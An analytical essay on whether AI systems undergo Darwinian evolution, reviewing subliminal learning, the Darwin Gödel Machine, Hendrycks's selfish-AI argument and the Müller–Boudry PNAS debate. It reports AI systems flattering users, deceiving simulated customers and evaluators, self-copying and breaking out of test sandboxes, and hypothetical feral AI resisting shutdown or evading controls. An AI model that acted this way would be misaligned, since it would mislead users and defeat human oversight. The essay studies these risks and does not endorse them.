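A model can also inherit traits from another model without receiving any of its weights, by training on text that the other model wrote. Developers often train a small model on a large one's answers, and the small model may unsurprisingly pick up habits that are visible in those answers. In 2025 Cloud and colleagues reported that traits can also pass through seemingly unrelated data, an effect they called subliminal learning. For example, a model trained on lists of numbers generated by a model with a strong preference for cats could acquire the same preference.

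Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, tested how robust the effect is. In one test, they told a "teacher", the small open model Qwen2.5-7B, that it loved wolves, and had it continue sequences of three-digit numbers. They discarded any reply containing anything but numbers and fine-tuned a "student" copy of the same model on 10,000 of the rest. They asked the student about its favourite animal in 50 wordings, 100 times each. Wolves appeared in 8.9% of answers before training and in as many as 50.4% afterwards.

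The effect depended heavily on the system prompt. The 50.4% figure comes from students trained and tested with a system prompt that introduces the model as Qwen. With no system prompt in the test, the figure fell to 12.9%. Students trained and tested with a prompt that introduced them as ChatGPT reached up to 97.9%, but when tested with the Qwen prompt, they mentioned wolves in about 1% of answers or fewer.

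Transfer also depended on the method of fine-tuning. Nief and colleagues used LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small add-on called an adapter. Transfer was strongest with adapters of intermediate size and disappeared when they trained all the weights. A preference for dolphins didn't transfer, and neither did any preference they tried in another model, Llama 3.1.

A trait that appears only under one prompt and one adapter size would not easily accumulate over many generations, so this kind of hidden inheritance looks like a weak basis for a long-run forecast. However, Cloud and colleagues also found the effect in OpenAI's models, and nobody outside the company can tell whether the LoRA explanation covers those results, because OpenAI doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service works.

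### Darwinian spaces

Because inheritance is this uneven, a yes-or-no answer about whether AI evolves would not be very informative. Godfrey-Smith's book *Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection* (2009) treats whether a population is Darwinian as a matter of degree. He represents each feature that matters for evolution as an axis of what he calls a Darwinian space, and each population as a point in that space. Textbook cases of natural selection lie in one corner, with marginal cases further away.

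The philosopher Daniel Dennett goes through the axes in a collection of reviews of the book (Dennett, Sterelny and colleagues, 2011). One is the fidelity of inheritance. If it is very low, mistakes destroy adaptations faster than selection can build them. Another is the smoothness of the fitness landscape, roughly whether small changes have small effects. Populations get stuck on poor designs when smoothness is low. A third is how far reproductive success depends on an individual's own features. If it depends mainly on luck, the population just drifts. Others include the amount of variation, the intensity of competition and the degree to which some members specialise in reproduction.

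Boudry and Friederich use this framework to argue that AI is a marginal case, emphasizing foresight and borrowing between lineages.

**Fidelity.** DNA copying initially produces about one error per 100,000 letters, and proofreading and repair reduce this to one in ten billion or fewer. Digital copying can be at least as accurate, so AI's copying fidelity is high if the unit is a file and low if it is a training recipe. Boudry and Friederich point out that Hendrycks leaves open whether variation in AI will come from copying errors or deliberate redesign. The Hugging Face data favour deliberate redesign, since copying errors wouldn't move thousands of models towards the same licences.

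Most biological mutations are small, but fine-tuning can adjust every parameter in a network, and engineers sometimes replace a whole design. Such large changes make calculations of how small advantages compound over time less useful, because a redesigned competitor may arrive before a slightly better variant has had time to spread.

**Borrowing between lineages.** Animals get nearly all their genes from their parents, whereas bacteria often pick up genes from unrelated neighbours. Similarly, AI companies copy one another's methods, and developers sometimes merge the weights of several models into one, although Laufer and colleagues found merges to be much rarer than other kinds of derivation. This borrowing makes it harder to predict which lineage will win. If a company discovers a better training method and its rivals adopt it within months, the company's models lose their advantage but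 the method keeps spreading, so a forecaster would do better to follow methods than models.

Engineers can partly foresee what a change will do before they try it. Boudry and Friederich consider this foresight the most important difference from ordinary evolution, and they think it would remain if AI systems took over the engineering. HUN-REN's summary of *Evolvable AI* presents the same foresight as a cause for alarm, because evolvable AI could pass on traits acquired during use and improve by design, without waiting for useful random mutations. The two positions are compatible, since foresight makes natural selection a worse explanation of a system's traits and also speeds up change.

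On the axis for reproductive specialisation, some AI models resemble an animal's body cells. Only an animal's germ cells (eggs and sperm) contribute to the next generation. Dennett describes how the other cells have largely stopped competing with one another in evolutionary terms, except when they turn cancerous. Godfrey-Smith calls such a change "de-Darwinizing". Quantised models are similar to body cells, and Laufer and colleagues left them out of their main analysis because they so rarely have offspring. The running copies of a chatbot that answer users' questions also leave no descendants, unless developers use the conversations for training. If one such copy somehow avoided being switched off, that behaviour would spread to later models only if it affected what developers trained or copied next.

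### Yudkowsky on corporations and exact copies

Even if a population reproduces, selection may have little time to shape it. The AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky made this argument about companies in an essay, *No Evolutions for Corporations or Nanodevices* (2007). He was responding to the view that selection pressure exists wherever competitors have limited resources and can pass on their characteristics, and he objected that these conditions don't establish how strong that pressure is.

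Companies compete, die and occasionally spin off new companies. But a company's character depends heavily on its senior people, who can't work in both the old company and the new one. If a company's descendants hardly resemble it after four generations, selection can accumulate over four generations at most, because the effects of earlier selection are lost. But DNA has only about one error per hundred million letters per generation, even though a generation involves many rounds of copying. DNA sequences therefore last long enough for a gene with a 3% advantage to spread through a population in 768 generations, and then for another gene that depends on the first to arise.

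Yudkowsky concludes that people, rather than selection, produce most of the complex features of companies. A complicated business plan might take thousands of bits of information to specify. Bankruptcy removes some bad plans, but this supplies only a few bits. Even picking the best of 1,000 plans supplies only about ten bits, because $2^{10}$ is 1,024.

Unlike companies, software can be copied exactly, so its thousandth copy can be identical to the first. Yudkowsky imagines self-replicating machines of molecular size whose instructions are encrypted so that any error scrambles them completely. No working variants would arise, and the covariance in Price's equation would be zero. Perfect copying therefore prevents evolution, as very poor copying also does.

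This second argument applies to sealed software but not to AI models as developers use them. Developers deliberately change a model when they fine-tune it, and computers then copy the changed version exactly. AI models therefore have both variation and lasting inheritance, a combination that neither companies nor the encrypted machines have.

AI models have still gone through few generations. Yudkowsky's conditions for complex adaptation include many rounds in which new individuals replace a large part of the population, and 40 generations of fine-tuning is far short of 768. A variant with a large advantage spreads faster. If it starts at 1% of the population and doubles relative to its rivals every generation, it makes up more than half by the seventh. So selection could quickly change which existing models are common, but it has had little opportunity to build anything intricate. For now,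 the intricate parts of AI systems come from engineers and gradient descent, though automated systems that run through thousands of generations could change that.

A commenter on the essay objected that harmful outcomes don't always need complex adaptations. If a self-replicating machine had a circuit that stopped it from copying itself, and a single mutation broke that circuit, one step of selection would be enough for the mutant's descendants to take over. The same could happen with an agent program that starts extra copies of itself and has a bug in the code that shuts them down. Yudkowsky's argument offers reassurance about elaborate evolved strategies, but very little about simple failures that increase copying.

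### The Darwin Gödel Machine

The Darwin Gödel Machine has both variation and descent, and AI produces the variation. Its name refers to Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical program that rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite is an improvement. Such proofs are almost never possible in practice, so Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, replaced them with tests. Their system starts from one simple coding agent and repeats the following steps:

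1. It picks a parent from an archive of agents. Agents with higher scores have a better chance, and agents that already have many working children have a lower one, but every agent has some chance.
2. The parent examines the logs of its own test results and proposes a new feature.
3. The parent writes the feature into a copy of its own code, which becomes the child.
4. The child attempts ten programming tasks. If it can still edit code, it attempts 50 more, and the most promising agents go on to a total of 200. (These are the numbers for SWE-bench, a set of real software problems.)
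5. The child joins the archive if it runs and can still edit code. Otherwise the system discards it.

After 80 rounds over about two weeks, the best agent solved 50.0% of the SWE-bench tasks, compared with 20.0% for the first agent. In a separate run on Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The language model inside the agents stayed the same throughout each run, so the gains came from the code around it. For example, the agents gave themselves more precise editing tools and began to make several attempts at a task and choose the best. The evolved code also worked better with a different language model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which scored 59.5% with it and 19.0% with the original agent's code.

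Zhang and colleagues ran two controls. In one, the original agent wrote all the modifications, so better agents couldn't use their skills to make better children, and progress soon tapered off. This suggests that agents in the full system inherited some ability to produce good variants, as well as the ability to solve tasks. In the other, the system kept only the latest working agent, so a single bad change could hold back every later agent. The full system could return to older agents and keep building on unpromising ones. Two ancestors of the best SWE-bench agent scored worse than their parents.

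This is evolution by Lewontin's conditions, but the designers defined fitness. They wrote the formula that determines an agent's expected number of children, and the agents can't edit the formula or the archive. Boudry makes a similar point about the benchmarks in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* and compares the system to a corn breeder. The archive also keeps every viable agent, so agents don't compete to stay alive. The experiment is good evidence that changes made by AI can accumulate over generations, but it provides no evidence that agents in such a system come to value their own survival, which gave them no advantage. Zhang and colleagues found no harmful behaviour, though they warn that a benchmark that leaves out safety could amplify misaligned behaviour across generations.

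Later systems have relaxed some of the restrictions. The Huxley-Gödel Machine, described in *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), guides its search with a measure of how productive an agent's clade is, meaning the agent and all its descendants. This is closer to how biologists think about long-run fitness, since an agent with a mediocre score may still have successful descendants. Live-SWE-Agent changes its own tools while it works on a task, instead of between generations. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), Hyperagents goes further than the Darwin Gödel Machine by letting the system edit the procedure that produces the modifications.

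### Measuring evolvability

AI systems have also copied themselves in tests, as Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) note in *Reply to Boudry*, though they add that this is not yet a result of evolution. If such abilities are spreading, regulators need some way to tell a system that could start evolving from one that couldn't. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, propose that risk assessments should ask, "Can this system become a lineage?" They would have assessors check for five properties:

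- The system can create new instances of itself without help.
- Its prompts, memories, adapters, tools, code or policies persist in a form that later versions inherit.
- It has ways to vary, such as rewriting, fine-tuning or merging.
- Something selects among the variants, whether a benchmark, user engagement, sales or success at evading controls.
- It has access to the outside world through browsers, cloud computing, robots or the like.

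The Darwin Gödel Machine has inheritance, variation and selection. An agent produces its own offspring, but only when the surrounding program selects it, and it runs in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what it can reach. An assessor would probably conclude that the system contains an evolutionary loop closed off from the outside world, which seems a more useful description than a benchmark score.

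Rana and Singh also want developers of powerful agents to meet conditions before release. For instance, agents could not acquire cloud computing or deploy themselves without supervision, and developers would have to be able to revoke any variant. The proposal is less precise than its title suggests. Rana and Singh ask for measurable thresholds but mostly list prohibitions and safeguards, and they don't say how faithful inheritance must be, or how fast variants must multiply, before a system counts as dangerous.

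Their most practical suggestion is that developers keep lineage records showing where each prompt, memory, adapter and merged model came from. Hugging Face's records are voluntary and cover little beyond labels. If developers kept full records and tested each variant for deception, an auditor could apply the Price equation to deception in real models.

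## Competition, human choice and the traits they favour

Inheritance and variation allow a population to evolve, but which traits spread among AI systems depends on what leads people or programs to copy one system instead of another. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argues that competition will favour selfish systems, and that people could lose control of their future as a result. His critics reply that people decide which AI systems to copy, and that most people want obedient ones.

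### Hendrycks's argument

The argument has two premises: natural selection may become a dominant force in AI development, and natural selection tends to produce selfish behaviour. Hendrycks concludes that the most influential AI agents will probably be selfish. He fills in the steps with a story, which he describes as hypothetical:

1. Companies and armed forces hand work to AI systems because the systems are cheaper and faster than people. Organisations that hold back lose to rivals that don't.
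2. At first, people check the systems' work carefully. After months or years without a serious mistake, they stop checking to save money. They also give vaguer instructions, along with access to bank accounts and the power to hire and fire.
3. Users adapt their agents in different ways, and some loosen the rules. One company tells its agent not to break the law, while a less careful one tells its agent not to get caught. The second agent can do everything the first can and more, so it tends to win, and other companies copy it.
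4. Agents that are hard to switch off last longer. If a company's daily operations depend on one agent and not on another, the company will drop the second one first.
5. AI systems begin to design their successors. A generation might take minutes, and the intentions of the original designers soon stop mattering.

A trait is selfish, in Hendrycks's sense, if it increases its bearer's own propagation at others' expense, intentionally or not. Male lions that kill their rivals' cubs are an example. He says that an AI that takes over someone's job is often behaving selfishly. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which restates the argument, also counts an AI as selfish if it helps people build more intelligent AIs that happen to be harder to understand. By this standard, spreadsheets were selfish when they took over bookkeepers' work. A definition this broad makes it easier to show that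 selection favours selfish AI, but it also makes the conclusion less alarming. Showing that selection favours deception and the pursuit of power takes further evidence.

Hendrycks's evidence that competition erodes safety comes mainly from the history of AI. Engineers could inspect the rules of Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion in 1997. Twenty years later, AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself and became much stronger, but nobody could tell from the program why it chose its moves. Large language models then picked up abilities that their developers hadn't planned, including explaining how to build a bomb. At each step, the systems performed better but their developers understood them less. This history is decent evidence that competition can reduce transparency, but it doesn't show that the less transparent systems succeeded by deceiving people or seeking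 power.

### Why kinship and reciprocity might not help

Evolution also produces cooperation. Vampire bats share blood with hungry neighbours, and worker ants spend their lives raising the queen's young. Hendrycks reviews the mechanisms biologists use to explain such cases and argues that they wouldn't protect people from AI.

One is kin selection. By a rule named after the biologist W. D. Hamilton, selection favours helping a relative if

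$$rb > c,$$

where $c$ is the cost to the helper, $b$ is the benefit to the recipient and $r$ is their relatedness. Full siblings have a relatedness of 1/2, so a tendency to help that costs one offspring can spread if the sibling gains more than two. (Hendrycks states the inequality the wrong way round, but his argument doesn't depend on it.) Between a person and an AI, $r$ is essentially zero, so no benefit is large enough. Two copies of the same model would have a relatedness of 1, which favours helping each other, possibly at people's expense.

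Reciprocity works only while both sides have something to offer. Hendrycks observes that people rarely cooperate with ravens because ravens can do little for them in return, and people might have as little to offer a far more capable AI. Competition between groups wouldn't protect people either, since a group of AIs would do better without human members unless the humans added something. He also considers whether more intelligent systems would be more moral. That would protect people only if reason could discover moral truths, those truths were good for humans, and the AIs acted on them.

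These points seem right about AI that no longer depends on people, but they don't help to show that AI will reach that stage. Dogs aren't related to people, and their tameness didn't have to come from kin selection. Tame dogs left more puppies because people chose them. As long as people control which AI systems are copied most, they can favour cooperative ones in the same way.

### Cowen asks for a model

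In *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?*, on the blog Marginal Revolution, the economist Tyler Cowen objected that Hendrycks had reached extreme conclusions without a formal model. Evolutionary biology and economics have many such models, and Cowen couldn't see why Hendrycks, who put the probability of doom above 80%, hadn't built one. He was also unimpressed by some of the anecdotes. Hendrycks illustrates bad incentives with the story that people in colonial Delhi began breeding cobras to collect a bounty on dead ones, which Cowen thinks is probably false.

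Cowen wanted the model to reflect that people will copy and recommend the AIs that please them, at least early on. Few people want a ruthless research assistant, so it isn't obvious that they would choose a ruthless AI. He also wanted it to include the contracts that economists study in principal-agent problems, where an employer who can't watch a worker ties the worker's pay to results. If an AI is indifferent to risk, its employer could give it the right incentives by letting it bear all the gains and losses from its work. An AI that dislikes risk would shirk somewhat under the best available contract, but would still do useful work. If it shirked completely, people would stop investing in it.

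The contracts would work only if the AI valued what they paid and people could enforce them. Cowen's first point is easier to model. Suppose an agent that cheats wins $g$ more business than an honest one, and users catch and scrap a fraction $p$ of cheating agents in each generation. If an honest agent has a fitness of 1, a cheating agent has a fitness of

$$w = (1+g)(1-p),$$

and cheating spreads when $p < g/(1+g)$. With a 10% gain, users have to catch at least 9.1% of the cheats per generation to stop the spread. With a 50% gain, they have to catch a third. In this model, cheating can spread even if every user hates it, because users can only reject what they notice. But it can also die out in a fiercely competitive market. Hendrycks and Cowen could both be right about people's preferences and still expect different outcomes, because the outcome depends on $g$ and $p$, and neither of them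 estimates those. Lo and Zhao have since built a fuller model, in which people and AI systems evolve together.

### The comparison with domestic animals

Boudry and Friederich think Hendrycks uses "natural selection" in two senses. He relies on Lewontin's conditions to argue that selection will act on AI, but dog breeding also meets those conditions. His examples of selection producing selfishness are lions, cuckoos and parasites, which evolved without human breeders. Biologists can treat natural and artificial selection alike, as Hendrycks does, but Boudry and Friederich point out that which traits evolve depends greatly on the kind of selection.

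Breeders selected many kinds of dog for obedience and low aggression, and often killed or refused to breed dogs that bit people. Competition among those dogs to reproduce could be as severe as among wolves, yet it favoured meekness. By the usual criterion, an animal is domestic if people control its reproduction. House cats are only partly domestic because most of them choose their own mates. Today's AI is thoroughly domestic by this criterion, since GPT-4 didn't produce GPT-5 by copying itself and outcompeting other models.

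Human-directed selection isn't necessarily safe. Some breeders have deliberately produced vicious dogs, and an army might breed AI for killing. Boudry and Friederich claim only that the result depends on what the breeders want.

Competing breeders might still produce something that none of them wants. Boudry and Friederich reply that aviation and nuclear power both became much safer in competitive industries. Passengers care about crashes, so an airline with a bad record loses customers. The bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie in 1988 exposed the airline's poor security and contributed to its bankruptcy. Boudry and Friederich admit that AI has far more uses than aircraft and is much harder to understand. But they add that breeders worked for thousands of years without knowing any genetics, although some of the potatoes they bred were poisonous.

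Competition made flying safer under strict regulation, and when customers could see the failures and had reason to care, since plane crashes are public and kill the airline's customers. Some harmful AI traits don't meet those conditions, which weakens the comparison with aviation. For example, a chatbot that manipulates its users might leave them satisfied.

A capable AI might also work out what its developers are selecting for and pretend to be docile. Boudry and Friederich answer that this explanation of how selfishness evolves is circular, because an AI that hides selfish aims must already have them. A Darwinian explanation would require selfishness to build up over many generations without the developers noticing and selecting against it. This is a fair reply to the claim that selection would create selfish aims from nothing, but it is weaker if training produces a deceptive variant by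 accident, because selection then only has to preserve it.

Boudry and Friederich make an important concession about AI that "goes feral", meaning that it reproduces without human supervision. They would expect the survivors of many generations of competition for money and computing power to seek dominance and resist being switched off. They can't rule out that an accident or a malicious person will start such a process. They add that very intelligent AIs might plan their own evolution instead of leaving it to undirected selection. That offers limited comfort, because domestication favours docility through human choice, and people wouldn't be doing the choosing in this case.

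### What people have favoured so far

Users have favoured flattery. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because it flattered people and endorsed bad ideas. OpenAI later said it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which had probably weakened the signal that limited flattery. People who tried the update before its release had liked it, and OpenAI went ahead even though some of its expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off.

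Hendrycks had warned in 2023 that training on human approval could produce a "yes man". Boudry and Friederich could also cite the episode, because OpenAI noticed the trait and removed it almost at once. In the small model above, flattery raised $g$, but it was so easy to notice that $p$ was high too. The episode is therefore weak evidence about what would have happened with a subtler trait.

Not all users reward flattery. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) reports that some people who noticed ChatGPT flattering them stopped conversing with it and used it only for practical tasks. Many believed that OpenAI had made the model agreeable on purpose to keep them engaged, though their belief is not evidence of the company's intent. In *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, Heylighen (2026) agrees with Boudry and Friederich that selection for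 usefulness makes AI submissive instead of domineering. But he warns that submissiveness can itself cause harm, because a submissive chatbot can encourage people's delusions, and he cites cases that ended in psychosis or suicide.

The traits buyers favour depend on what they can check. In the market experiment by Pilgrim and colleagues, fines for wrong answers led to accurate agents, while charges for longer answers led to inaccurate ones. *Moloch's Bargain* (2025) studies language models trained to win over simulated customers, voters and social media users, who couldn't easily check the models' claims. A 6.3% gain in sales came with a 14% rise in deceptive marketing, and a 7.5% gain in engagement came with nearly three times as much disinformation. Deceptive strategies also emerged, intensified and then persisted in *Evolving Deception* (2026), where agents competed in a bidding game and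 repeatedly revised their own strategies. Both results come from simulations, and real customers may punish deception more because they can demand refunds or sue.

Developers select models for performance and for good scores on alignment tests. Boudry cites Will Rinehart's argument that pressure to release new models has given companies strong incentives to build better alignment tools, and that scores have risen. How reassuring this is depends on how well the tests measure alignment. In *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence*, Eicher (2026) simulated a population of models that each hold a set of "beliefs". Each belief has a true value to the world and a signal that shows up on an alignment test. A belief is deceptive if its value is negative but its signal is positive. In each generation, models with better test scores tend to leave more copies.

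If the correlation between value and signal is $\rho$, the expected share of deceptive beliefs at the start is

$$\frac14 - \frac{\arcsin\rho}{2\pi}.$$

The starting share of deceptive beliefs is 25% when the test is uninformative ($\rho = 0$) and about 10% when $\rho = 0.8$. With the uninformative test, selection raised the share to 34.7% on average. With a perfect test ($\rho = 1$), there are no deceptive beliefs at the start, so selection has none to spread. Selecting more strongly on the test score made the population settle faster but hardly changed the final share of deceptive beliefs. Eicher reduced deception significantly without losing test performance only when combining mutation, tests that adapted and evaluators that improved over time.

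In this simulation, people do all the selecting and none of them wants deception, yet it can spread. But the "beliefs" are only random numbers, so the simulation can't show how often real alignment tests fail this way.

Evidence about regulators comes mostly from older industries. Aviation rules helped make aircraft safer, and nuclear rules made reactors safer. But regulators can also reduce the spread of something useful. Some analysts think nuclear rules became strict enough to hold back a technology that was already safe.

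Adversaries want AI that can attack and avoid detection. The Brighter Side of News' *Evolvable AI could push technology into a new phase of evolution* reports that researchers have already used evolutionary search to find prompts that break chatbots' safety rules and ways to steal models. People who write computer viruses have long designed them to alter their own code to get past antivirus software.

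People have selected AI for docility, but also for flattery and the ability to attack. Simulated audiences have rewarded deception. There is much less evidence that anyone has selected for AI that tries to preserve itself.

### The exchange in PNAS

In a paper on evolvable AI published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in April 2026, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry distinguish two scenarios. In the breeder scenario, people set the criteria for success and control reproduction. In the ecosystem scenario, selection arises from an open environment and human control erodes. They argue that selfish replication in an ecosystem reliably leads to cheating, parasitism and deception, even among very simple programs such as those in Tierra, a digital world where programs copy themselves and compete for memory.

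Boudry replied in May with *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (Quillette, 2026), and later with a PNAS commentary condensed from a longer essay. Müller and colleagues answered the commentary in July, and Boudry responded on his blog. Both sides accept that undirected selection would be dangerous and that human-directed selection is different. They disagree about which kind of selection AI is heading towards.

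### Whether many selectors amount to undirected selection

Anyone can copy and modify an AI model whose weights are public. Müller and colleagues, whom Boudry quotes, object that the comparison with domestic animals assumes central control, whereas users, hobbyists and competitors all influence which models spread. They think this looks "less like husbandry and more like ecology". They add that a company may select models for docility, but platforms can later select the same models for engagement, and criminals can select them for offensive ability.

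Boudry replies that selection by many separate people still counts as breeding. Medieval crops and most dog breeds came from the choices of thousands of people, often made without thinking about breeding, and not from a central programme. He compares people who breed addictive AI to a tobacco company designing cigarettes. In both cases, he argues, the harm comes from people who want a profit, not from undirected selection.

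This part of the dispute is mostly about the word "selection". Darwin described an intermediate kind, "unconscious selection", in which people keep their favourite animals without intending to change the breed. Whichever label we apply to a crowd of users, the predictions about which models they will copy stay the same. The same goes for the word "selfish". Müller and colleagues ask who was controlling whom when people bred cannabis for more THC, the compound that causes the high. Boudry and Friederich had already called it misleading to say that a cocker spaniel's genes manipulate people by making it cute. Nobody in this exchange disputes that people bred both the cannabis and the spaniels, or why they did so.

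Whether a trait spreads can depend on how the stages of selection fit together, which is an empirical question. Suppose a trait makes a lab 30% less likely to release a model but makes users 10% more likely to copy it. If every new model has to pass through the lab first, the two effects multiply, giving the trait a relative fitness of $0.7 \times 1.1 = 0.77$, and it dies out. If instead 80% of new variants come from users copying models and 20% come from the lab, the effects average to $0.2 \times 0.7 + 0.8 \times 1.1 = 1.02$, and the trait slowly spreads despite the lab's efforts. Müller and colleagues' worry is therefore more serious for open models than for a chatbot that one company runs on its own computers.

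Boudry also argues that a variety of selectors makes it less likely that all AI will evolve in one direction, just as dog breeders produced both greyhounds and poodles. That would be true if the selectors favoured different traits. But in *Moloch's Bargain*, models trained to win sales, votes or attention all became more deceptive, which suggests that people with different aims can favour the same trait.

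### Whether breeding for intelligence is different

Breeders selected cattle for milk and maize for large ears, traits that don't help the organisms escape human control. Developers select AI for cognitive ability, which, according to HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, will make AI systems both more able and more likely to deceive people and escape their control. Boudry responds that developers have selected chess programs for playing strength for decades, and the programs now far surpass every grandmaster but are no harder to control.

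Neither comparison is close. Breeders selected many animals for tameness, so they changed how easy the animals were to control as well as how they looked. A chess program's skill is useless outside chess, but an agent that can write code and find security flaws has much of what it would need to copy itself onto another computer.

This disagreement is about facts, and breeders have a way of stating it precisely. When two traits tend to vary together, selecting for one also changes the other. If Lande's equation covers two traits, the change in average controllability $c$ is

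$$\Delta\bar c = G_{cc}\,\beta_c + G_{ci}\,\beta_i.$$

Here $\beta_c$ and $\beta_i$ are the strengths of selection for controllability and for intelligence, and $G_{cc}$ is the heritable variation in controllability. $G_{ci}$ is the covariance between the two traits, which is negative if more intelligent variants tend to be harder to control.

Suppose the variance in controllability, $G_{cc}$, is 1, and developers select weakly for controllability (0.1) and strongly for intelligence (0.4). If the covariance between the two traits is zero, as Boudry's chess example suggests, controllability rises by 0.1 per generation. If the covariance is $-0.5$, controllability falls by 0.1 per generation, even though developers select for it. Neither side has measured this covariance. Researchers could estimate it by testing many variants of a model for both traits.

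In their July reply, Müller and colleagues add that breeding can go wrong because developers can only evaluate a complex AI by its "phenotype", its outward behaviour, and may miss rare catastrophic failures. Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, replies that all breeders had to judge by phenotype until recently. He is right, but a missed failure can do more harm in an AI, because a company may run the same model for millions of people, while a breeder who misjudges a dog has only one bad dog. If a model fails disastrously once in 100,000 tasks, a test of 10,000 tasks has less than a 10% chance of catching the failure. Over ten million tasks in use, it would happen about a hundred times.

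The two sides also disagree about whether current models deceive anyone. Müller and colleagues say that deception gives AI leverage over people, whether it evolved or emerged from training. Boudry thinks that models only appear to deceive, because they continue stories in the style of the human writing they learned from. He argues that false eyespots help a moth reproduce, but that deceiving people does not affect a deployed language model's future propagation.

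This disagreement is again partly about the meaning of a word, since a person who acts on a false answer is misled whether or not the model had an interest in misleading them. But Boudry's claim about propagation is empirical, and it looks too strong. If a model misleads the people who evaluate it, they may release it, copy it and train later models on its output. Boudry is more convincing when he says that companies retrain models they catch deceiving, so that the overall effect of deception on fitness may well be negative.

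### Whether imperfect containment breeds resistance

Antibiotics kill susceptible bacteria and leave the resistant ones to multiply. Müller and colleagues argue that controls on evolving AI will likewise select for AI that can get around them, unless the controls are completely effective. Boudry accepts this mechanism, and even thinks that self-replicating AI will probably get loose at some point and would be very hard to eliminate.

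The requirement that defences be completely effective is too strict, though. Suppose that uncontrolled copies of an AI double in number every day, and that defenders delete 99% of ordinary copies but only 50% of a resistant variant. Each day, an ordinary copy leaves 0.02 survivors on average, and a resistant copy leaves 1. A resistant variant that starts at one in a million will make up most of the population after four days. This is the effect that Müller and colleagues describe, but the variant's numbers are only holding steady. If defenders deleted 60% of the resistant copies, each would leave 0.8 survivors on average, and the variant would die out too.

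Containment can therefore succeed without being perfect, as long as every variant leaves fewer than one surviving successor per copy. Health workers eradicated smallpox without vaccinating everyone, but it remains the only human disease that people have eradicated. Defenders against AI would also face variants that didn't exist when they designed their controls. Acting quickly would reduce this risk, because an AI that makes fewer copies before it dies out has fewer chances to produce a resistant one.

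Boudry expects a long arms race instead of a catastrophe, because computer viruses and antivirus software have competed for decades without a disaster and parasites rarely wipe out their hosts. He would use docile AIs to hunt the feral ones. He mentions one exception, the large animals that humans drove to extinction in the Pleistocene, and explains it by the unusual intelligence of the hunters. AI could have the same advantage. According to The Brighter Side of News, Müller and colleagues give another exception, cyanobacteria, which made much of the planet hostile to earlier forms of life by releasing oxygen, without hunting or infecting anything. The comparison with parasites also assumes that feral AI would continue to need people, as it would at present because people maintain the computers and power stations.

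### How near the danger is

Müller and colleagues asked in their original paper whether AI was approaching "a kind of Wuhan moment". Boudry objected that the COVID-19 virus came from a lineage that had evolved in the wild for a very long time, whereas AI has always been domestic. They replied that he had misread them, and that they meant people knew before the pandemic how new animal diseases could arise and could have regulated the risks more strictly. Boudry doubts that anyone had identified all the ways in advance. Neither version of the analogy helps estimate how soon AI might begin to evolve on its own.

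Tests of self-copying are better evidence. In their reply, Müller and colleagues cite one test in which AI systems copied themselves without being explicitly prompted to, and another in which models exploited security flaws to copy themselves onto other machines. A reader who commented on Boudry's latest essay described a real incident in which agents running on OpenAI models broke out of an isolated test environment and hacked Hugging Face. These cases undermine Boudry's remark that AI systems sit idle until someone asks them for something. They don't yet show an ecosystem, which would require copies that persist outside human control, differ from one another and pass on their differences over many generations. But they suggest that the ability to copy is no longer the main obstacle to one.

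Müller and colleagues would act before that evidence arrives. They invoke the precautionary principle, under which a lack of scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible harm. They also say they share Hendrycks's intuition. Boudry responds that experts in machine learning may know little about how goals evolve, but this is a weak objection to the paper because two of its three authors are evolutionary biologists. His better objection is that precaution can itself cause harm. He blames it for deaths from air pollution where countries rejected nuclear power, and for blindness where they kept out Golden Rice, a crop modified to provide vitamin A.

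Boudry, like Müller and colleagues, supports a ban on releasing self-replicating AI agents. This would burden few people, since hardly anyone has a legitimate need to release one. Müller and colleagues also want central human control over all AI reproduction, which must be "absolute and complete", according to the HUN-REN announcement. Taken literally, that would cover the ordinary fine-tuned models that people share on Hugging Face, and the case for it depends much more on how close the danger is than the case for the ban does.

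## A model of AI systems that design their successors

Unlike dogs, crops and viruses, AI systems might design their own successors, and this difference limits what either side of the PNAS exchange can learn from those examples. Jack Clark of Anthropic wrote in June 2026 that AI systems could soon design, build and train more capable successors on their own, according to Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* (2026). They haven't reached that point. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found in October that AI was taking over some parts of AI research but people remained involved.

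In April 2026, Kenneth Harris published a mathematical model of what selection would do if AI systems took over designing their successors. People in the model still control selection by deciding how much computing power each system gets, but they can only choose among the successors that existing systems propose.

### Survival of the flattest

Harris starts from a standard biological model of selection and mutation. In each generation, organisms multiply according to their fitness, and random mutations then make the offspring differ from their parents. One can picture this as a landscape in which position stands for an organism's traits and height for its fitness. If mutations are large, a population on a tall, narrow peak does badly, because most offspring land far down the slopes. A population on a lower but broader peak can do better in the long run, an effect biologists call "survival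 of the flattest".

For organisms with two traits and a bell-shaped peak, the population on the peak eventually multiplies in each generation by

$$\lambda = \frac{f_0}{1+k}, \qquad k = \frac{r + \sqrt{r^2+4r}}{2}.$$

Here $f_0$ is the height of the peak and $r$ is the variance of the mutations divided by the squared width of the peak. A narrow peak of height 2 with $r = 1$ has a long-run growth factor of 0.76. A broad peak of height 1 with $r = 0.01$ has a factor of 0.90, so its population outgrows the other even though its best organisms are only half as fit. Both populations would shrink if left alone, but their shares depend only on the ratio of their growth factors. The broad peak's population grows 18% relative to the narrow peak's each generation, or more than fivefold over ten generations.

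Narrowness lowers a peak's growth factor more when more traits can go wrong. With twenty traits instead of two, the growth factors would be about 0.0001 for the tall peak and 0.37 for the low one.

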